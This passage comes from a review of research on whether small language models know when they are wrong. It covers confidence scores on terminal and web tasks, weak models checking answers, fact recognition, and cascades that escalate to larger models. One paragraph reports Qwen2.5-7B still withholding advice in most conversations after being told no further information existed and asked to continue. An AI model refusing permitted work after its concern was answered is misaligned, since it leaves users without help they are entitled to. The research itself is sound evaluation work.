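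Terminal work allows less of this, because commands create files and change settings that affect later steps. The researchers therefore repeated the test with three models on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. The table shows AUROC at different points in the work.

| Model | Total parameters | 20% | 50% | 70% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
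| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 billion | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GLM-4.7 | 355 billion | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

In these tasks, confidence became useful earlier than in the web searches, and the models changed direction less often. The smaller Qwen model's confidence was less informative than the larger one's during the work, but almost as informative at the end. This could be an effect of size, but the comparison covers only one pair of models on 89 tasks, and GLM-4.7, the largest of the three models, did worst at the end. In the web searches, the 27-billion-parameter model's final AUROC averaged 0.86 over three tests, compared with 0.80 for the 1-trillion-parameter model. There is therefore no sign that, above 27 billion parameters, larger models are generally better at judging a finished run. The study includes no model small enough for a laptop or phone.

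The results suggest that it is better to act on a low score at the end of a run than partway through. Li and colleagues tested two ways of using confidence in the web searches. One made the model stop and rethink whenever its confidence dropped, and the other let it finish and restarted it if its final confidence was low. Restarting gave higher accuracy for a similar number of steps in both models they tried. Of the runs that ended with confidence below 80%, 95% had failed, but these made up only 46% of all failures. Of the runs below 80% at the halfway point, 68% went on to fail, barely more than the 62% failure rate across all runs.

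### Repeated attempts and choosing among them

A small model takes little enough compute to run many times on the same task. On TBLite, Tmax-9B solved 55.1% of tasks in one attempt and 84.0% at least once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 solved 72.8% and 92.0%. The gap shrank from 17.7 percentage points to 8.0, and Suvarna and colleagues conclude that repeated attempts make up for much of the small model's disadvantage.

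Part of this comes from the ceiling at 100%. In one attempt, Tmax-9B failed about 1.7 times as often as GLM-5.2. After 32 attempts, Tmax-9B had 16 unsolved tasks and GLM-5.2 had 8. GLM-5.2's odds of success were about 2.2 times Tmax-9B's in both cases. Qwen3.5-9B did gain on GLM-5.2, whose odds fell from 3.7 times Qwen3.5-9B's to 2.0 times. Qwen3.5-9B's success rate rose from 42.0% in one attempt to 85.0% after 32, slightly above Tmax-9B's. This suggests that Tmax-9B's extra training mostly made it more reliable on TBLite tasks that Qwen3.5-9B could already solve occasionally. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Tmax-9B stayed ahead of Qwen3.5-9B after 32 attempts, with 61.8% against 56.2%.

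These figures count a task as solved if any attempt passes the hidden tests. A developer without those tests has to choose which attempt to use. To measure this, Suvarna and colleagues took the 32 attempts Qwen3.5-9B had made at each task and gave every model the same logs of commands and outputs, without the private reasoning. The model wrote a short analysis of each attempt and scored it from 0 to 1, and the researchers submitted the attempt with the highest score. They then computed how much of the possible improvement over a random choice the model achieved:

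$$\text{gain recovered} = \frac{\text{success of chosen attempts} - \text{success of random attempts}}{\text{success of perfect choice} - \text{success of random attempts}}.$$

| Model choosing | TBLite success | Terminal-Bench 2.1 success | TBLite gain recovered | Terminal-Bench 2.1 gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 42.0% | 21.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.2% | 35.8% | 28% | 41% |
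| Tmax-9B | 55.4% | 37.2% | 31% | 45% |
| GLM-5.2 | 64.6% | 44.0% | 53% | 65% |
| Perfect choice | 85.0% | 56.2% | 100% | 100% |

This compares model sizes more fairly than the forecasts do. All three models judge the same attempts, so differences in their own success rates can't distort the result. The attempts also belong to the same task, so a general sense of which tasks are hard doesn't help. The small models still chose much better than chance, but GLM-5.2 did better than they did on both benchmarks. That supports the argument that judging work takes much of the same ability as doing it.

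However, the paper's contrast between a shrinking gap in solving and a lasting gap in choosing results partly from how the two are measured. With one candidate there is nothing to choose, so every model scores the same, and the gap in choosing can only grow from zero as candidates are added. With 32 candidates on TBLite, Tmax-9B trailed GLM-5.2 by similar margins on both, 9.2 points at choosing and 8.0 at solving.

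Qwen3.5-9B also showed no advantage in judging its own attempts. It recovered 28% of the gain on them, while Tmax-9B recovered 31%. On Tmax-9B's attempts, the two models recovered 22% and 23%. Qwen3.5-9B reached 54.2% on TBLite by choosing among 32 of its own attempts, about what Tmax-9B scored with a single attempt. A perfect choice among those 32 would have scored 31 points higher.

GLM-5.2's advantage varied with whose attempts the models were judging. When the models judged GLM-5.2's attempts on TBLite, GLM-5.2 recovered 74% of the gain, while the small models recovered 31% and 32%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GLM-5.2 recovered 52% and the small models 44% and 47%. Small models can therefore be somewhat useful even for checking a stronger model. Based on the TBLite figures, letting Tmax-9B choose among GLM-5.2's attempts would raise GLM-5.2's success rate from 73% to about 79%.

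A model can correctly expect to fail at a task and still not recognise its failures afterwards. Qwen3.5-9B gave itself an 18% chance of solving one task, and solved it in 1 of 32 attempts. But when it read the logs of those attempts, it scored 31 of the 32 as successes, although the prompt told it to be strict and not to trust the agent's own claims of success. The attempt it chose passed 3% of the time, the same as a random choice would. GLM-5.2 read the same logs and picked the successful attempt every time, so the logs contained enough evidence that Qwen3.5-9B failed to use.

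The researchers chose this task as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is. The wider comparison includes only one frontier model, and its two small models are closely related, so another small model might do better or worse than both.

The models also judged the attempts only by reading them. Suvarna and colleagues suggest letting the models write and run tests on the finished work, which could give a small model clearer evidence than a long log. But the model would have to choose the right tests, and when GPT-5 reviewed failed attempts on TBLite, it found that checks that didn't cover the task's requirements were more common in the small models' work than in GLM-5.2's.

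## Whether a weaker model can check a given answer

A model that can't solve a problem might still notice that a proposed solution is wrong, just as someone who can't factor a large number can check two proposed factors by multiplying them. GLM-5.2 chose better than two small models among the same attempts at terminal tasks, but three checkers are too few to show how checking depends on ability. Testing that requires many checkers of different strengths judging the same set of solutions.

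Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, used 15 models both to solve problems and to check solutions. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. The 4,444 problems covered mathematics, college-level knowledge and reasoning about short texts. Each model answered every problem 64 times, and the researchers kept eight of those answers, four right and four wrong where possible. The checking model received the problem and one answer, wrote out its reasoning, and labelled the answer "correct" or "incorrect".

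The 64 answers also gave the researchers their other two measures. A model's strength is the share of its answers that were right, and a problem's difficulty is the average of that share across models. They scored checkers by the share of right answers accepted (the true positive rate, TPR) and the share of wrong answers rejected (the true negative rate, TNR). Balanced accuracy is the average of the two:

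$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\mathrm{TPR} + \mathrm{TNR}}{2}.$$

It is 0.5 for a checker that guesses, and also for one that accepts everything. For a yes-or-no verdict it equals the AUROC.

### When solving ability helps

Across all problems, better solvers were better checkers, but the relationship changed with difficulty.

On problems of medium difficulty, which models solved in 40% to 50% of attempts, models got steadily but modestly better at checking answers as their own solving ability rose (correlation above 0.9). In mathematics, Qwen3-32B solved about 80% of these problems and checked answers with a balanced accuracy of about 0.75, compared with 0.70 for a model that solved about half of them.

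On hard problems, checking accuracy levelled off as solving ability rose. Among mathematics problems that models solved in 20% to 30% of attempts, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both checked answers with a balanced accuracy of about 0.7. On hard problems in the other two subjects, solving ability made almost no difference to checking accuracy. Zhou and colleagues think that reliable checking requires a level of ability that none of their models had on these problems. If so, a much stronger checker could still do better.

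A model that can solve a problem can't always check answers to it accurately. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest mathematics problems, but their accuracy at checking answers differed by about 0.1.

Checkers often worked by solving the problem themselves and comparing answers. Suppose a checker does only this, solves a share $s$ of the problems, and has a probability $m$ of matching a wrong answer when its own answer is wrong. Then

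$$\mathrm{TPR} = s, \qquad \mathrm{TNR} = 1 - (1-s)\,m.$$

On a question with three options, a checker that always picks a wrong option has $s = 0$ and $m = \tfrac{1}{2}$. Its balanced accuracy is 0.25, which is worse than guessing. Zhou and colleagues use this argument to explain why some checkers scored below 0.5 on hard reasoning questions. (They attribute the correct rejections to matching wrong answers, but these come from wrong answers that differ.)

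The same habit makes checkers reject correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on checkers' errors, reports a false rejection rate of 49.0% on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest. Zhou and colleagues found that in 39.1% of GPT-4o's false rejections on hard problems, GPT-4o had made a mistake in its own solution. Difficulty had no consistent effect on how many wrong answers the checkers caught.

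### Errors made by stronger models

If stronger models make more plausible errors, weaker checkers should miss more of them. To test this, Zhou and colleagues used only problems on which every model had made at least one error, and compared one wrong answer from each. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Nearly every checker, including two that reasoned at length, showed the same trend in all three subjects. Weaker models more often contradicted themselves, made basic mistakes or gave no final answer, and such errors are easy to notice.

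The direction of this effect is well supported, but the drop from 68% to 17% probably overstates its size. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B belong to the same family and may make the same mistakes. Errors in the answer key could also contribute, because when the key is wrong, a strong model's correct answer counts as an error and a checker that accepts it loses a point.

Strong checkers miss these errors too. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to filter answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did nearly as well as GPT-4o when the answers came from strong models. But neither raised accuracy by more than about 10 percentage points in those cases, so the similar results are only weak evidence that the smaller model is a good checker.

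Such a filter can do little when the solver is strong. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of right answers. If a weak solver is right half the time and the checker catches 68% of its errors, the error rate falls from 50% among all answers to 26% among accepted ones. If a strong solver is right 90% of the time and the checker catches 17% of its errors, the error rate falls only from 10% to 9.3%.

For the same reason, weak solvers gain more than strong ones from a good checker. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering with GPT-4o cut the gap between Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B from 10.3 points to 2.5. That is a favourable case, since over all the problems in a subject, the filter mostly closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weaker and a stronger solver.

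### Checking frontier mathematics

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, tested checkers on much harder problems. They collected 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and human experts graded all 1,860 steps. A step counted as wrong if it contained an error or relied on an earlier one, and 42% of the steps were wrong. The researchers asked 29 models to grade the same steps. In the last column below, a flawed solution counts as caught if the checker rejected any of its steps.

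| Checker | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | Flawed solutions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 13% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97% | 15% | 32% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 10% | 16% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93% | 38% | 58% |
| Qwen3-32B | 92% | 36% | 50% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 93% | 57% | 77% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95% | 62% | 80% |
| GPT-5 mini | 95% | 67% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% | 94% |

The weakest checkers accepted most steps, whether right or wrong. Qwen2.5-7B accepted 84% of the right steps and 87% of the wrong ones, so its approval was no evidence that a step was right. A 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model, built to score mathematical steps, caught only 7% of the wrong ones and accepted 75% of the right ones.

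Size explains much less of this than reasoning does. Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before answering, caught nearly four times as many wrong steps as Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't. Qwen3-8B also did slightly better than Qwen3-32B. Raising gpt-oss-20B's reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased the harmonic mean of its TPR and TNR from 60% to 71%. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 quick judgments from the same model barely helped.

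Pandit and colleagues also asked whether checking is easier than solving. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each graded their own solutions, and on most problems they graded a larger share of steps correctly than they had solved correctly. The researchers find this encouraging because a checker may not need to be as strong as the solver.

However, a checker can pass this test very easily. If a share $s$ of the steps is right, the share that a checker grades correctly is

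$$s \cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-s)\cdot \mathrm{TNR}.$$

A checker that accepts every step therefore scores $s$, the same as the solver. Over the whole set, $s$ is 58%. Llama 3.3 70B graded 61% of the steps correctly but missed nine in ten of the wrong ones. The comparison can thus favour checking even when a model misses most errors.

### Recognising a fact without recalling it

A model may recognise the answer to a factual question even when it can't produce it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, studied this with 150 invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease. They trained eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on ten rewordings of each fact. As training went on, they asked each model to give the answer, to confirm it when it was supplied, and to reject a false one.

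With very little exposure to a fact, the models could neither recall nor verify it. With moderate exposure, they could tell the true answer from a false one but not produce it. With enough exposure, most could do both, though Phi-4 Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, remained better at recognizing true answers than producing them. After further training on unrelated facts, recall collapsed while recognition faded more slowly and stayed higher in the larger models.

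Davidson and colleagues found the same pattern in frontier models, using real facts that the web covers to different degrees. GPT-5.4 gave the right score for only half of a set of basketball games from around 2013, but it confirmed the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. A small model could therefore be useful for checking facts that it has seen but can't recall, though it will be no help with facts it has hardly seen.

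Models have more trouble rejecting outdated answers. When the researchers replaced a fact in the training data, the models began to give the new answer but still confirmed the old one. The researchers also supplied the false answers in the main tests, which may be easier for a model to reject than its own best guess. Within the GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 lines, smaller models lost more of their ability to reject false statements than to confirm true ones, which is a drawback when their job is to catch errors.

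### Checking one's own answers

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared how well models check their own answers, answers from other models in their family and answers from models in other families. The models had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the nine tests ranged from Sudoku to graduate-level science. The study measured how much more accurate the accepted answers were than all of the solver's answers taken together. This gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from other families.

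Models that were better at solving problems accepted more of their own and their family's wrong answers, but slightly fewer from other families. When a stronger model checks itself, it is checking a stronger model's errors, which are harder to catch. This probably explains part of the trend without any favouritism.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) separates the two effects. Six models judged the same set of wrong answers to questions about medical images, without knowing which model had written each one. The odds of a checker accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own, after adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were. At those odds, a checker that accepts 40% of other models' wrong answers would accept 61% to 85% of its own.

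Lu and colleagues suggest another reason why self-checking adds little in newer models. These models may already check their work while solving a problem, which leaves fewer errors for a second check to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The effect of size on self-checking is less clear. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found that Qwen models improved between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, but that models of similar size from different families weren't equally reliable.

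### Many weak checkers together

A developer might try to make up for weak checkers by using many of them. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, built a system called Weaver for this. It gives more weight to better checkers, and it estimates how good each one is mostly from how the checkers agree and disagree, with a few labelled questions. Weaver assumes that the checkers' errors are independent once it is given whether the answer is right. The odds that an answer is right ($Y = 1$) after verdicts $s_1, \dots, s_m$ are then

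$$\frac{\Pr(Y=1 \mid s_1,\dots,s_m)}{\Pr(Y=0 \mid s_1,\dots,s_m)} = \frac{\Pr(Y=1)}{\Pr(Y=0)} \prod_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\Pr(s_i \mid Y=1)}{\Pr(s_i \mid Y=0)}.$$

The researchers sampled many answers to each question and used several methods to choose one. These are average accuracies over four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge:

| Solver | How the answer was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
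| Llama 3.1 8B | Most common answer | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Weaver, checkers up to 8 billion parameters | 70.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | First answer | 68.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Plain average of ten highly ranked checkers | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Weaver, checkers up to 72 billion parameters | 87.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Perfect choice among 100 answers | 91.9% |
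| o3-mini | First answer | 86.7% |

With the 70-billion-parameter solver, Weaver achieved about 82% of the improvement over the first answer that a perfect checker would have achieved. The weights matter a great deal, since a plain average of ten checkers gained less than one point. But this result doesn't show that small checkers can replace a strong one, because some of the checkers were as large as the solver and o3-mini was compared only as a solver. The test with an 8-billion-parameter solver is more relevant to small models. In that test, Weaver added 12.8 points and brought the solver close to the accuracy of voting with the 70-billion-parameter one.

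Saad-Falcon and colleagues also trained a single checker of about 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver, and it kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy. They trained it on 80% of a dataset and tested it on the rest, so the result is little evidence of how it would do on a new kind of task.

The gains shrank as the researchers added checkers, because the checkers shared biases on hard questions. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this in ten models acting as judges. The average correlation between the errors of two judges was 0.21. With $n$ judges and an average correlation $\rho$, the equivalent number of independent judges is

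$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.21} \approx 3.5.$$

If the correlation stayed the same, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. Hossain and colleagues found a stronger correlation among the accurate frontier models they tested, including models from different companies.

A majority vote among weaker checkers can be less accurate than the best single checker. In *STRIVE* (2026), a test of plausibility judgments, the majority verdict of five weaker checkers was right on 33% of a set of 30 items, while the best of the five was right on 47%. All 11 checkers in the study failed on the same five of those items. Some items were ambiguous, so some of these errors are disagreements with the human labels.

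Repeating a check has a similar limit. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) treats the chance of a false acceptance as different for each error. For example, a checker might always accept 20% of a solver's errors and accept each of the others 30% of the time, for an average of 44%. If three checks were independent, about 9% of errors would pass all three. Instead, about 22% would pass, because the checker accepts the same 20% every time. The paper therefore recommends measuring a checker on the solver's own errors rather than on invented ones.

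### Checks that don't depend on the model

A proof checker such as Lean accepts only proofs that follow its rules. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that this limits false acceptances however the proof was produced, which isn't generally true when a trained model does the checking. A calculator or the rules of Sudoku can check answers in the same way. When such a check exists, a small model's poor judgment matters much less, because the model only has to run the check and report the result.

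These checks cover a limited range of work. Lean can't process every mathematical proof, and *Pramana* (2026) notes that software tests miss bugs. Long arguments, advice and many factual claims have no comparable check.

Telling a model to check its work more thoroughly doesn't necessarily make it do so. In *Verification Behavior Across Five Qwen2.5-Instruct Checkpoints*, Yin (2026) gave models a seven-step procedure for examining flawed reports, which included auditing the data and verifying results by another method. Among the models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, all 60 replies had at least one section that the procedure called for, on predictions or on the limits of the conclusion, but only one reply contained a real diagnostic check, the same number as without the procedure. The study used only three reports, and other AI models rated the replies, but it suggests that readers shouldn't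 take an orderly verification report as evidence that the model checked the work.

### What a small model's verdict is worth

Pandit and colleagues' results suggest that a small reasoning model's rejection of a solution can be much more informative than its approval. By their percentages, Qwen3-8B rejected 92 of the 200 solutions, and 91 of those were flawed. It approved the other 108, of which 67 were flawed. The rejections look more accurate partly because 79% of all the solutions were flawed. Qwen3-8B also didn't always object to the right step, and when the researchers asked for the first wrong one, it found it in only 23% of the flawed solutions.

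A checker's objection is therefore a reason for someone to review the work rather than discard it, especially since checkers reject many right answers on hard problems. Its approval is a poor reason to skip that review unless the checker has a good record of catching the same solver's errors on similar tasks.

Most of these experiments also forced the checker to choose between "correct" and "incorrect", and weak models that can't follow a solution mostly pick "correct". In *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B approved 49 of 50 cases and Llama 3.3 70B approved 23. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b approved 17 and gpt-oss-120b approved 6. These figures measure leniency rather than accuracy, but they suggest a small model's default may be to approve.

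Adding "I can't verify this" as a third option would help only if the model used it at the right times. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest GPT-5.4 model that Davidson and colleagues tested, declined most questions about thinly covered facts but was less cautious when asked to verify an answer.

Yin tested a related kind of restraint with requests that lacked necessary information, such as "My model performs poorly. How do you think I should improve it?" The prompt told the models to withhold advice until they had that information, and a follow-up message said none was available and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-7B still withheld advice in 11 of 15 conversations, the 14B version in none, and the 32B version in 5. Three requests are too few to establish a trend, but the results don't suggest that larger models are better at refusing to judge what they can't assess.

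## Handing questions to a larger model or a person

A cascade sends a question to a larger model or a person when the small model's confidence in its answer is low. This tests whether low confidence predicts mistakes. If the confidence scores are informative, the questions sent on include more of the small model's mistakes than a random selection would, and the final answers are more accurate for the same money.

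### What escalation gains and costs

Suppose a system escalates a share $e$ of the questions. Its accuracy is the weighted sum of the small model's accuracy on the questions it keeps and the larger model's accuracy on the escalated ones:

$$A = (1-e)\,a_S^{\text{kept}} + e\,a_L^{\text{esc}}.$$

The small model runs on every question and the larger one only on the escalated share, so the average cost per question is

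$$C = c_S + e\,c_L.$$

This is cheaper than using the larger model for everything only if $e < 1 - c_S/c_L$.

For example, a small model might get 70 of 100 questions right, and a larger one 90 at ten times the cost. The system sends 30 of the questions to the larger model. If the small model's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, those 30 are a random selection, so the small model correctly answers 49 of the 70 questions it keeps, and the larger model correctly answers 27 of the other 30.

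If the small model's confidence is informative, most of its mistakes are among the escalated questions. Suppose it gets 60 of the kept questions right and would have got only 10 of the escalated ones right. The escalated questions are probably harder for the larger model too, so suppose the larger model gets 24 of them right.

| | Uninformative confidence | Informative confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers kept | 49 of 70 | 60 of 70 |
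| Right answers after escalation | 27 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| System accuracy | 76% | 84% |
| Cost (larger model alone = 10) | 4 | 4 |

Both systems beat the small model's 70%, so an improvement over the small model alone does not show self-knowledge. Escalating a random 30% of the questions closes 30% of the gap between the two models. Using informative confidence scores to choose which 30% to escalate closes 70% of the gap here, and only the extra 40 percentage points are due to the scores. The right baseline is therefore random escalation at the same rate.

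The small model's overall accuracy $a_S$ is also a weighted sum over kept and escalated questions. Substituting it into the first formula gives

$$A = a_S + e\,\bigl(a_L^{\text{esc}} - a_S^{\text{esc}}\bigr).$$

The gain from escalating questions to a larger model depends on how much better that model does on them. If a question is too hard for the larger model as well, escalating it doesn't help, even if the small model correctly flagged its own answer as likely wrong.

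### Grading students' explanations

Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, tested cascades on a scoring task at Khan Academy, an online education organisation. High-school students solved a mathematics problem, then explained their reasoning to a chatbot. A model read each conversation and judged whether the student had met a criterion for understanding the concept. The test included 2,100 of these judgements, from 1,200 conversations about four problems. Three experts also made each judgement, and their majority verdict counted as correct.

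Students had met the criterion in only 25% of the decisions, so a program that always said "not met" would be 75% accurate. Burleigh therefore used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of decisions on which the model and the experts agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given each one's share of "met" decisions. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. The program that always returns "not met" has $p_o = p_e = 0.75$, so its kappa is 0.

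Three small commercial models each gave a judgment and then a confidence from 0 to 100. A larger model from the same vendor scored all of the same decisions, so Burleigh could calculate the result of every possible confidence threshold. For each pair of models, the study used the cheapest threshold that kept kappa within 0.02 of the larger model's, or the best available if none did. The "gap closed" column below follows from the three kappa columns.

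| Small model, larger model | AUROC | Escalated | Kappa, small alone | Kappa, cascade | Kappa, larger alone | Gap closed | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 | 0.857 | 7% | 0.783 | 0.802 | 0.819 | 53% | 76% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, GPT-5.4 | 0.757 | 47% | 0.677 | 0.763 | 0.770 | 92% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Pro | 0.678 | 13% | 0.740 | 0.783 | 0.810 | 61% | 81% |

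Haiku's confidence separated right judgments from wrong ones better than stated confidence did in most of the studies above. Its cascade came close to Opus at 76% lower cost and with a 61% shorter median response time. Burleigh reports no statistically detectable loss relative to Opus, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.039 to +0.005. The gap between Haiku and Opus is 0.036, so the result is also consistent with the cascade being no better than Haiku alone.

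There was also little to gain from handing decisions to Opus, which was right on 92.9% of them, compared with 91.7% for Haiku, a difference of about 25 decisions. Using Haiku alone would have saved 83% of the cost. Haiku had a higher kappa than GPT-5.4 at less than a quarter of the price, so choosing a better small model can matter more than adding a second stage.

The study has no random baseline, but escalating decisions at random would close roughly the same share of the kappa gap as the share of decisions escalated. All three cascades did much better. Even Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which used only three confidence values, closed 61% of the gap by escalating 13% of the decisions. Burleigh concludes that the quality of the confidence signal is the bottleneck and cites Gemini as the failure. Gemini's confidence did identify decisions worth escalating, but nearly all the others had the same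 top value, so a developer who wanted to escalate more than 13% would have had to escalate everything.

Burleigh attributes GPT-5.4-nano's high escalation rate to underconfidence, but the wide performance gap between it and the larger model is a more likely reason. A lower threshold would cancel out underconfidence, and the study chose each threshold based on the results it produced. This pair had the widest gap, so its cascade had to close 78% of the gap to get within 0.02 of the larger model, while the Claude cascade had to close only 44%.

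Haiku's confidence partly reflected how hard a decision was for people. It averaged 91% when the three experts agreed and 83% when they split, and it was lower on decisions that took them longer. On the decisions Haiku escalated, its kappa was 0.21 and Opus's was 0.47, so escalation helped, but Opus was still much less reliable than usual.

The study's seven criteria all came from mathematics, and experts usually agree on them. The results may not carry over to essays or to vaguer criteria.

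### Disagreement among samples in very small models

In *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Mudgal (2026) tested cascades that start with much smaller models (0.36 to 1 billion parameters) and escalate to models with 1.5 to 4 billion. The questions were multiple-choice or yes-or-no.

One possible trigger was token entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token. It averaged less than 0.01 bits in 91% of combinations of model pair and dataset, for right and wrong answers alike, so no threshold could separate them. Mudgal attributes this to very small models skipping any reasoning and writing a short answer with near-certainty.

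The other main trigger was semantic entropy over five sampled answers, which can reach $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B answered D with a token entropy of zero, but five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. Their semantic entropy is

$$-0.4\log_2 0.4 - 3 \times 0.2\log_2 0.2 = 1.92 \text{ bits}.$$

That was above the threshold of 1.34, so the system passed the question to Qwen2.5-3B, which correctly answered B. The table shows how much this kind of escalation changed accuracy, averaged over five datasets.

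| Small model | Larger model | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion) | +26.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | +20.8 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion) | +18.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | +8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | +5.0 |
| SmolLM2-360M | SmolLM2-1.7B | +3.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 4B | −3.0 |

These gains are weak evidence of self-knowledge. Using the same trigger, SmolLM2-360M gained 3 points with one larger model and 26 with another. Mudgal rightly concludes that the quality of the larger model matters a great deal, so the size of the gain is a poor measure of how well the small model chose which questions to escalate.

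The study has no random-escalation baseline and doesn't report how the larger models score on their own. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, the best pair escalated 80% of the questions and accuracy rose from 20% to 65%. Random escalation at that rate would have done equally well if Phi-3.5-mini gets about 76% right by itself:

$$0.2 \times 20\% + 0.8 \times 76\% \approx 65\%.$$

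That cascade probably saved no computation either. If computation is proportional to parameter count and all answers are equally long, drawing five samples from a 0.36-billion-parameter model takes 1.8 units, and passing 80% of questions to Phi-3.5-mini takes $0.8 \times 3.8 = 3.0$. The total is 4.8 units, compared with 3.8 for giving every question to Phi-3.5-mini.

Some scores also suggest that the program failed to read the answers. WinoGrande questions have two options, so guessing gives 50%, but Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 5% to 8% and Llama 3.2 1B scored 0%. If a small model's answers are unreadable, passing its questions to a larger model that follows the format will raise accuracy even when the small model was right.

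Each score is based on only 20 to 50 questions. SmolLM2-360M got 70% of WinoGrande questions right in one run and 40% in another, with no change to the model. The threshold is the average semantic entropy of the model's correct answers to 15 calibration questions, so for a model with 20% accuracy, it is averaged over about three answers.

The finding about token entropy is doubtful too. An entropy that close to zero means the model gives its chosen letter a probability above 99.9%. Five samples should then match more than 99% of the time, yet Qwen2.5-0.5B gave four different letters. Either the calculation missed some of the model's uncertainty or the samples came from a different setup, and the paper doesn't explain which.

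The most informative failure is Gemma 3 1B, which shows the undetectable ignorance described earlier. It gave the same answer in nearly every sample, right or wrong, so its semantic entropy stayed near zero and never triggered escalation, even though it got only 45% of the harder science questions right.

### Which signal to use

*Confident or Seek Stronger* (Chuang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight confidence signals in over 1,500 settings. The study used eight small models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, 14 datasets, and either Llama 3.1 70B or GPT-4o mini as the larger model.

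Perplexity and two probes were consistently the best signals. Perplexity is computed from the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, and probes are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. One probe was trained on labelled questions from the same dataset, and the other only on questions from the remaining 13 datasets. Stated confidence did consistently poorly, whether the model gave it with the answer or in a second reply. P(True) was erratic. For Phi-3.5-mini, it worked well on a set of arithmetic problems but failed on common-sense questions.

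The success of perplexity conflicts with Mudgal's finding that token probabilities are useless in very small models. Both studies included Llama 3.2 1B, and perplexity couldn't have ranked that model's answers if its token probabilities were always close to 1. Chuang and colleagues tested far more settings, so their result is the safer guide for models of 1 billion parameters or more, though they tested no smaller models.

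Chuang and colleagues' results on stated confidence may not apply to newer commercial models. Burleigh got a good AUROC from Haiku's stated confidence, and Haiku is probably much more capable than any of the small models they tested.

In *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026) based escalation on its expected benefit, not on low confidence alone. They ran Llama 8B and Llama 70B on a calibration set, computed confidence from the models' token scores, and calibrated both models. They then grouped the questions into bins by the small model's confidence and measured how much more confident the larger model was, on average, in each bin. The system places a new question in a bin by the small model's confidence and escalates it if the larger model's expected advantage in that bin is big enough.

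Calibration normally can't improve a cascade, because it doesn't change how the small model's answers rank by confidence. It can improve this method, which compares the confidence of two models and needs both on the same scale. In Hao and colleagues' tests, the calibrated version did better than the uncalibrated one on all five language datasets.

They summarised performance over all escalation rates. Let $G(e)$ be the share of the accuracy gap that the cascade closes when it escalates a share $e$. The score is the area under this curve:

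$$\mathrm{APGR} = \int_0^1 G(e)\,de, \qquad G(e) = \frac{A(e) - a_S}{a_L - a_S}.$$

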